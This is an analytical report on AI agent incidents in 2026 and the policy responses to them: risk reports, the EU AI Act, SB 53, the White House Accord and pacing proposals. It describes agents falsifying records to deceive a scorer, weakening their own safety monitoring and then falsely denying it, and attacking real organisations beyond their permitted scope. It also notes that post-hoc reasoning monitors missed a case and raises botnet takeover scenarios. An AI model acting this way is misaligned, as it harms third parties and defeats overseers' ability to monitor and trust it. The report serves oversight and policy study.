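Agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small trials of a way to deceive the scorer. There were far too many transcripts for people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that METR did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive, and METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

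People could not have done the work without AI in the time available, so even this outside check relied partly on it. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them much fuller data. The extra time on site helped, and METR substantially revised its findings after each return.

### Other cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident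 "completely unacceptable".

In two later cases, OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

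After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic staff searched about 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The search missed a fourth incident, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

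In all four incidents, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), also by Anthropic, describes what followed:

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept asserting that it was in a simulation |
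| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data in bulk from a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of uninvolved third parties | Decided that it was in a replica of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

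In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning referred to the internet as part of the exercise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company told Congress much the same in a letter it later walked back. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were reckless and that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

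The main support for this conclusion came from re-running Mythos 5 from various points in its incident and editing what it saw. Stronger signs that its targets were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

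Anthropic also found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

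The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, during which the model attacked real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

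### What the incident records leave out

These cases show that some models will attack real targets while pursuing a task, but not how often. The UK institute's figure was nine runs in 43, or about one in five, while the three incidents that Anthropic announced in July involved six runs out of 141,000, or about one in 23,500. The figures differ so much largely because the UK institute repeated an exercise with the internet switched on, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have been able to get online, whether or not it had any reason to. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, where Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely because nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

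The number of unreported cases is also unknown. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and, according to The Decoder, documented dozens of incidents. A company that searches thoroughly will report more cases than one that does not look, so a long list may be a sign of diligence. No list would include incidents that an AI successfully concealed. METR wants companies to log all incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including what motivated the agents. This would make the lists more comparable, but someone would still have to notice the misbehaviour.

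The records of past incidents also don't show what more capable systems would do. The agents at OpenAI never found a general way to fool the scorer, despite days of collective effort. More capable systems might attempt more because they are more likely to succeed, or less because they are better trained.

### When "low risk" means limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. It argued that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop many of the remaining threats. Anthropic nevertheless raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

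In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

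Their reasons matter more than their agreement. A model might have a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic, a 0.1% chance of being able to do it, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.005%. If a later model is just as likely to make the attempt but has a 20% chance of being able to succeed, the risk rises 200-fold to 1%, even though alignment and safeguards are no worse. A low rating that depends on the model's lack of capability is therefore little evidence that alignment methods work, and it may not last long when capabilities are growing quickly.

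Developers would also need to notice when the middle number changes. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment with much greater access, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

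Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Better access would help future reviewers, but they would still lack settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, a gap Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who was one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, adds that when a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught it to game the benchmark.

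### Preparing society for AI that misbehaves

McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the summer's incidents were failures of containment and that decades-old security practices still determine the outcome. He concludes that if nobody can be sure powerful systems are aligned, it makes sense to limit the damage they could do. Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would probably not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, though it says Claude should behave well even when other protections fail.

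Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, named this approach "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). It means speeding up the technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software, vaccines and cleaner indoor air. Buterin distrusts plans that put one company or government in charge of AI, and he thinks people can stay safe without concentrating power that way if defence has the advantage.

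Jamie Bernardi and colleagues developed a related idea in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Controlling who builds a dangerous capability gets harder as more developers can afford to build it, so the paper also calls for society to reduce the harm the capability does once it has spread. It distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. For fraud with cloned voices, these could be a law against making the clones, a second identity check at the bank, and compensation for victims.

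Biosecurity shows why protections inside AI models are not enough. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, to stop people getting help with chemical or biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed that one of these protections had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei says Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Early detection of outbreaks, better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment would help whichever model an attacker used. They would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money would be useful even if the fears about AI proved exaggerated. But they take years to build, and a company can add a classifier much sooner.

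In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want to make resilience central. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and treat alignment as only one part of a broad portfolio. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that society can depend on keeping them from bad actors.

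Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart that measures how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the power seriously but not the obstacles, because they expect superintelligence to overcome them. Kapoor and colleagues think some of the industry's strongest critics assume the same, and so concentrate on slowing AI. People who take the obstacles seriously but not the power tend to defend existing institutions as they are. People in the "missing quadrant" take both seriously. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms society, and want to use that time to reform institutions.

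Part of their evidence is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or courts overnight. It gives less reason to doubt that AI will help attackers, because an attacker can check whether a break-in worked and doesn't need any institution to adopt new technology.

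### The PHP flaws: defenders in a hurry

Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, found two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).

The defenders had found the flaws first, which is how defensive acceleration should work. But word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before fixes were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had exploited the flaws on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell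 exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

A fix does nothing for a website until someone installs it, and it can also show attackers where the flaw was. If the share of unprotected servers halves at regular intervals, the share still exposed when attackers are ready is 2^(−*a*/*h*), where *a* is the time attackers need and *h* is the time in which defenders protect half the remaining servers. With invented figures:

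| Attackers need | Defenders protect half the remaining servers every | Servers still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 days | 25% |
| 1 day | 5 days | 87% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 25% |

If AI makes attackers ten times faster, defenders must also become ten times faster to keep the same share of servers safe. AI can help defenders find flaws and write fixes, but people still have to test each fix on their own systems and decide when to interrupt a service to install it. This is the kind of organisational bottleneck Kapoor and colleagues describe, except that here it slows defenders.

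Skipping the tests is also risky. The US National Security Agency had one of a string of technology failures in mid-November, and the director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), reported no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Resilience therefore requires systems that can keep working, or recover quickly, when a hurried repair goes wrong.

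The defenders may also have been lucky in who found the weaknesses. At the end of October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that friendly testers had carried out most of the important hacks in the recent wave. He credits this for the lack of major damage, but thinks the luck will run out.

### An attacker that outthinks its defenders

Most of these defences assume an attacker whose methods people can anticipate. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win by means its opponents have not imagined. If they are right, adding more of the familiar defences would not save anyone. The incidents show a mild version of this problem. OpenAI did not anticipate that agents in separate test environments would organise themselves, and Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor meant to catch reckless behaviour.

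Narayanan and Kapoor had answered this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the danger comes from power, which they define as the ability to change the world, and that intelligence alone does not provide it. An AI also needs access to computers, money and equipment, which people can withhold or divide among many systems. Defenders can also use capable AI, so an attacker would not face unaided humans.

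This reply is persuasive while people control what AI agents can access. It weakens as companies give agents more authority, and it fails if agents can obtain access nobody meant to give them, as they did in July. Relying on defensive AI also raises again the question of whether that AI can be trusted. Trust matters less for finding software flaws, because people can check a reported flaw by reproducing it, than for deciding whether another AI's behaviour is suspicious.

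Defenders may not have equally capable AI. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal to OpenAI, so the victims could not have used it to protect themselves. Buterin has recognised that defence might need more time, and in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he suggested building the means to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

Hugging Face shut the agents out within about two days of the main attack, which supports the case for resilience. But many of the agents' runs had already ended by then, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified. In the reasoning METR examined, the agents that tampered with their records were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not the people who might stop them. An AI determined to stay hidden and keep its access would be a much harder test.

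## Laws and voluntary commitments: the record so far

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post (reported by the Chinese business news service Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). Many lawmakers want earlier and fuller information, and some also want the power to act on it.

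### How rules could lower existential risk

Testing before release can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still change or withhold the model. Incident reports let other companies and governments learn from a near miss. Security requirements make it harder for a thief, or the model itself, to copy the model's weights (its parameters). Outside auditors can question a company that has convinced itself its model is safe. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, gives companies a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. If the evidence of danger is serious enough, a government may also need the power to stop a release.

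Some of these ideas reached Congress in a 2024 Senate bill explicitly aimed at existential risk. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have created an office to test the most advanced models for extreme risks before deployment. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), ARI president Brad Carson called the bill the first comprehensive legislation on the subject.

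Liability is the weakest of these tools against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit justifies only a hundredth of the precautions society would want. Nobody could sue after an extinction. Liability can still help if the causes of a catastrophe also produce smaller accidents, since a company that has to pay for those accidents has a reason to fix the causes.

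Controls on releases also don't cover models that companies use internally. A company can use a model for months before selling it, and may never sell a model that does AI research inside the company. The think tank IFP therefore wants Congress to make companies disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, require incident reporting, and protect whistleblowers.

The main laws contain these measures to very different degrees:

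| Measure | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Required | Developers must publish and follow their own plan | As in California |
| Incident reports | Required for serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Security of weights | Required | Part of the developer's own plan | As in California |
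| Outside audit | Regulator can evaluate a model itself | Not required | Not required |
| New liability to victims | No | No | No |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | No | No |

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Until then, only the EU and California laws are in force, and only the EU can take a model off the market.

### Which models the laws cover

All three laws use training compute to decide which models deserve the most attention. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California and New York set the line ten times higher, at 10²⁶. For an ordinary language model, a rough estimate is

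training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × units of text used in training

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens of text, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold but below the American one.

Compute is easy to count, but it measures danger only roughly. Better methods produce equally capable models with less compute, and a small model can be trained on a large one's answers. The European Commission can therefore designate a model below its threshold. California's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts start-ups, however capable their models are.

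### Europe: strong powers and a small office

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to correct faults and have models withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The duties also cover foreign companies that sell in the EU. The Commission has opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models.

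Three weeks later the office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) treats them as the start of active enforcement. They are a sensible first step, but a much weaker measure than recalling a model. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's three investigators needed six days at OpenAI for a single incident, so a team of 36 could not examine many companies in that depth.

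The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. The delay does not affect the duties on the most powerful models, which matter more for existential risk.

### California and New York: disclosure with modest fines

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of models. The summaries cover the period before release, when an AI that does research might already be working on its successor. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

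The duty to report incidents is narrow, so the law may miss many of the early warnings it was written to collect. Most of the events that count involve death, injury, or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would have qualified.

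The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. To see what difference the size of a fine makes, take a company with $50 billion in revenue that could fix a fault by delaying a release, at a cost of $200 million. Suppose that it has a 50% chance of getting caught if it doesn't:

| Law | Largest fine | Expected fine | Cheaper choice |
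|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $750 million | Delay |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | Release |

A small fine alone would not change a company's decision about a major product, but it still has some value because the company would also have to consider bad publicity and lawsuits.

Both states considered stronger laws. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

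### No federal override yet

The White House has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation could displace conflicting state laws. None of these is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state law.

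Even so, pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. The original law mainly addressed discrimination, so the change matters little for existential risk, but California and New York may face the same tactics.

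Only Congress could settle the matter with a clear statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act also cover. In November Trahan proposed instead that the federal rules be a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive.

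OpenAI has also asked for a federal framework, but one that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. Khan (2026) calls this idea "reverse federalism" in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

Senators discussed a tougher bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their unpublished draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. Companies could challenge a block in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by late September. As drafted, the bill would have been a good trade for people worried about existential risk, because no state now has the power to stop a release.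 It would be a bad trade if Congress kept the override but dropped the power to block models.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A bill would still need the signature of a president who has promised never to "stifle" AI.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

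The administration prefers voluntary arrangements. In June, it issued an order inviting companies to submit their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before release, but the order gave officials no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). By August, officials had agreed on the details with leading companies and decided not to publish them.

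*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports some of the terms, citing people familiar with them. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Their own staff would apparently have only limited access to it during the review, which would partly cover internal use. But a company may already have used earlier versions for months by then, and the review seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download.

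On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is the administration's new name for AI in general. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies building frontier models should have:

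1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

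The accord created no legal duties and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to go further and pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. In July, he had proposed mandatory government testing of the most advanced models (Axios, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). A single objection defeats a unanimous consent request, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*, 2026), so the result doesn't show how a full vote would have gone.

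In October the White House gave the accord an overseer, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. The force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification, and one of its leaders is building a system for reporting incidents. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. But Stan (2026) notes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

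In early December the companies agreed that by 31 December each should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The list of companies now names SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX owns.

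Because the accord sets dates, anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but the dates do little to ensure that the auditor is any good. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason not to offend it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which some factories continued to hire their own pollution auditors, while others were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The randomly assigned auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

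The accord's signatories could adopt all of these reforms without a new law. AI auditors would still have a harder job than the ones in Gujarat, because an AI model, unlike a factory's smoke, can detect an inspection and behave differently during it.

The accord's internal teams also depend on managers heeding their warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

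On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a second voluntary agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that it promises shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The shared alerts are its most useful addition, because a company that knows how a rival's model escaped a test can check its own models for the same problem.

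### What companies promised before, and what they kept

Before the accord, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks that defined intolerable levels of risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. If every developer kept that promise, it would amount to a conditional halt.

Several companies have since weakened their promises or made them more conditional. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. In Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports instead, which at least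 allow outsiders such as METR to criticise its reasoning in detail.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first publicly acknowledge any such change and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The company had also promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that share.

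Outside graders have found patchy compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores used public evidence, so they measure what outsiders can verify better than they measure what companies do. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored badly.

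*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the plans themselves, scoring 12 of them between 8% and 35% against standards from other dangerous industries. A company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would have scored only 52%. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of winter 2025, the highest overall grade was a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to prevent existential harm. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, so readers may want to discount its choice of criteria, but the other two studies also found large gaps.

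SB 53 now gives some of these frameworks legal force by requiring large developers to follow the ones they publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to that model. Outsiders had a text to hold the company to, but OpenAI had written it, and a vague framework is safer for a company than a precise one. SB 53 also allows a company to change its framework if it publishes its reasons.

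### A real start, or self-regulation that will fail?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as largely done, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the White House that trust and innovation do not conflict, because "Safety is how trust is earned." If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to be careful and need less regulation.

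Some evidence supports this view. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing of the accord. No law required it to do so. Voluntary agreements can also change quickly, and they may establish routines that a later law makes compulsory. The accord allows for that possibility.

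But customers mostly reward safety they can see. A business that buys a model will notice if it deletes files, and can switch to another supplier. It cannot detect a small increase in the chance that some future system will escape human control, and it would bear only a tiny share of the loss. AI companies are therefore most likely to neglect the risks that matter most here. Kaplan's explanation for dropping the pause also suggests that even a company that takes these risks seriously may not keep a promise that hurts its business when its rivals have made none. A law that applied to all of them would remove that excuse, at least within one country.

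One of the two main arguments against heavier rules is that only large companies can afford to comply. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that the government's secret review would lead customers to prefer "government-approved" models, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the review a "de facto licensing regime". The objection is strong against the review, because the scheme is unpublished and a few dominant companies discussed its terms with officials. It is much weaker against SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. Trahan shares the concern about secrecy but concludes that the country needs better rules rather than fewer, and she wants a civilian agency to supervise AI in public.

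The other argument is national advantage. Trump describes AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place". The effect of a rule on a country's lead depends on how long it delays the country's companies. If capabilities double every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, they grow by about 21% in a month. A country with a six-month lead that held back each release for 30 days would still be five months ahead, and could keep training its next model during the delay. A licensing process that took a year and also stopped training would eliminate the lead, unless rivals faced a similar delay.

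By this calculation, countries can accept the short reviews and reporting duties now under discussion, but the measures that would do most to prevent a catastrophe are the ones they would least want to adopt alone. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted even that, because America was ahead.

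## Slowing development: the proposals and the models of what delay buys

Proposals to slow AI differ mainly in what must happen before development can continue. Under pacing, companies keep training more capable models but take longer over each step. A conditional pause stops that training until developers meet a specific condition, such as showing that they can reliably monitor what their models do. An indefinite halt stops it with no date or agreed conditions for resuming.

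### From a six-month pause to pacing

The first widely known proposal was a pause of fixed length. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories, in an open letter, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory paused training.

The institute's next major statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The ban would not apply to weaker AI. The statement did not specify how to tell when a project had crossed into superintelligence, or who would decide that scientists agreed.

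Few people in this debate want humanity never to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, but the philosopher Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that month and 1,386 by mid-September. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They warn that automated AI research could produce systems too capable for anyone to understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

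The statement calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need. It doesn't call for anyone to slow down yet, and it was easy to sign because it required nothing of the companies. Still, it is significant that so many people who profit from fast progress want to be able to slow it. Some had reservations. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

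### Amodei's three steps

In September, Dario Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of capabilities now. His first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI increasingly helps build its next generation. His second is the attack on Hugging Face, which showed him what a group of misaligned agents will try. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

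He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show these behaviors, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

The comparison with bacteria is overstated. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, which OpenAI released only 14 months after the pause letter. Researchers could probably have learned something useful from the models of 2023, though less than from today's.

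Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
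3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic has committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals do. A notice published alongside Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) announces a pilot project towards embedded evaluations at OpenAI.

Embedded evaluators would fix a weakness of earlier reviews, which is that short visits seem to miss a lot. METR's investigators revised their account of the Hugging Face attack after each return visit to OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could also see how a company uses a model internally before any release.

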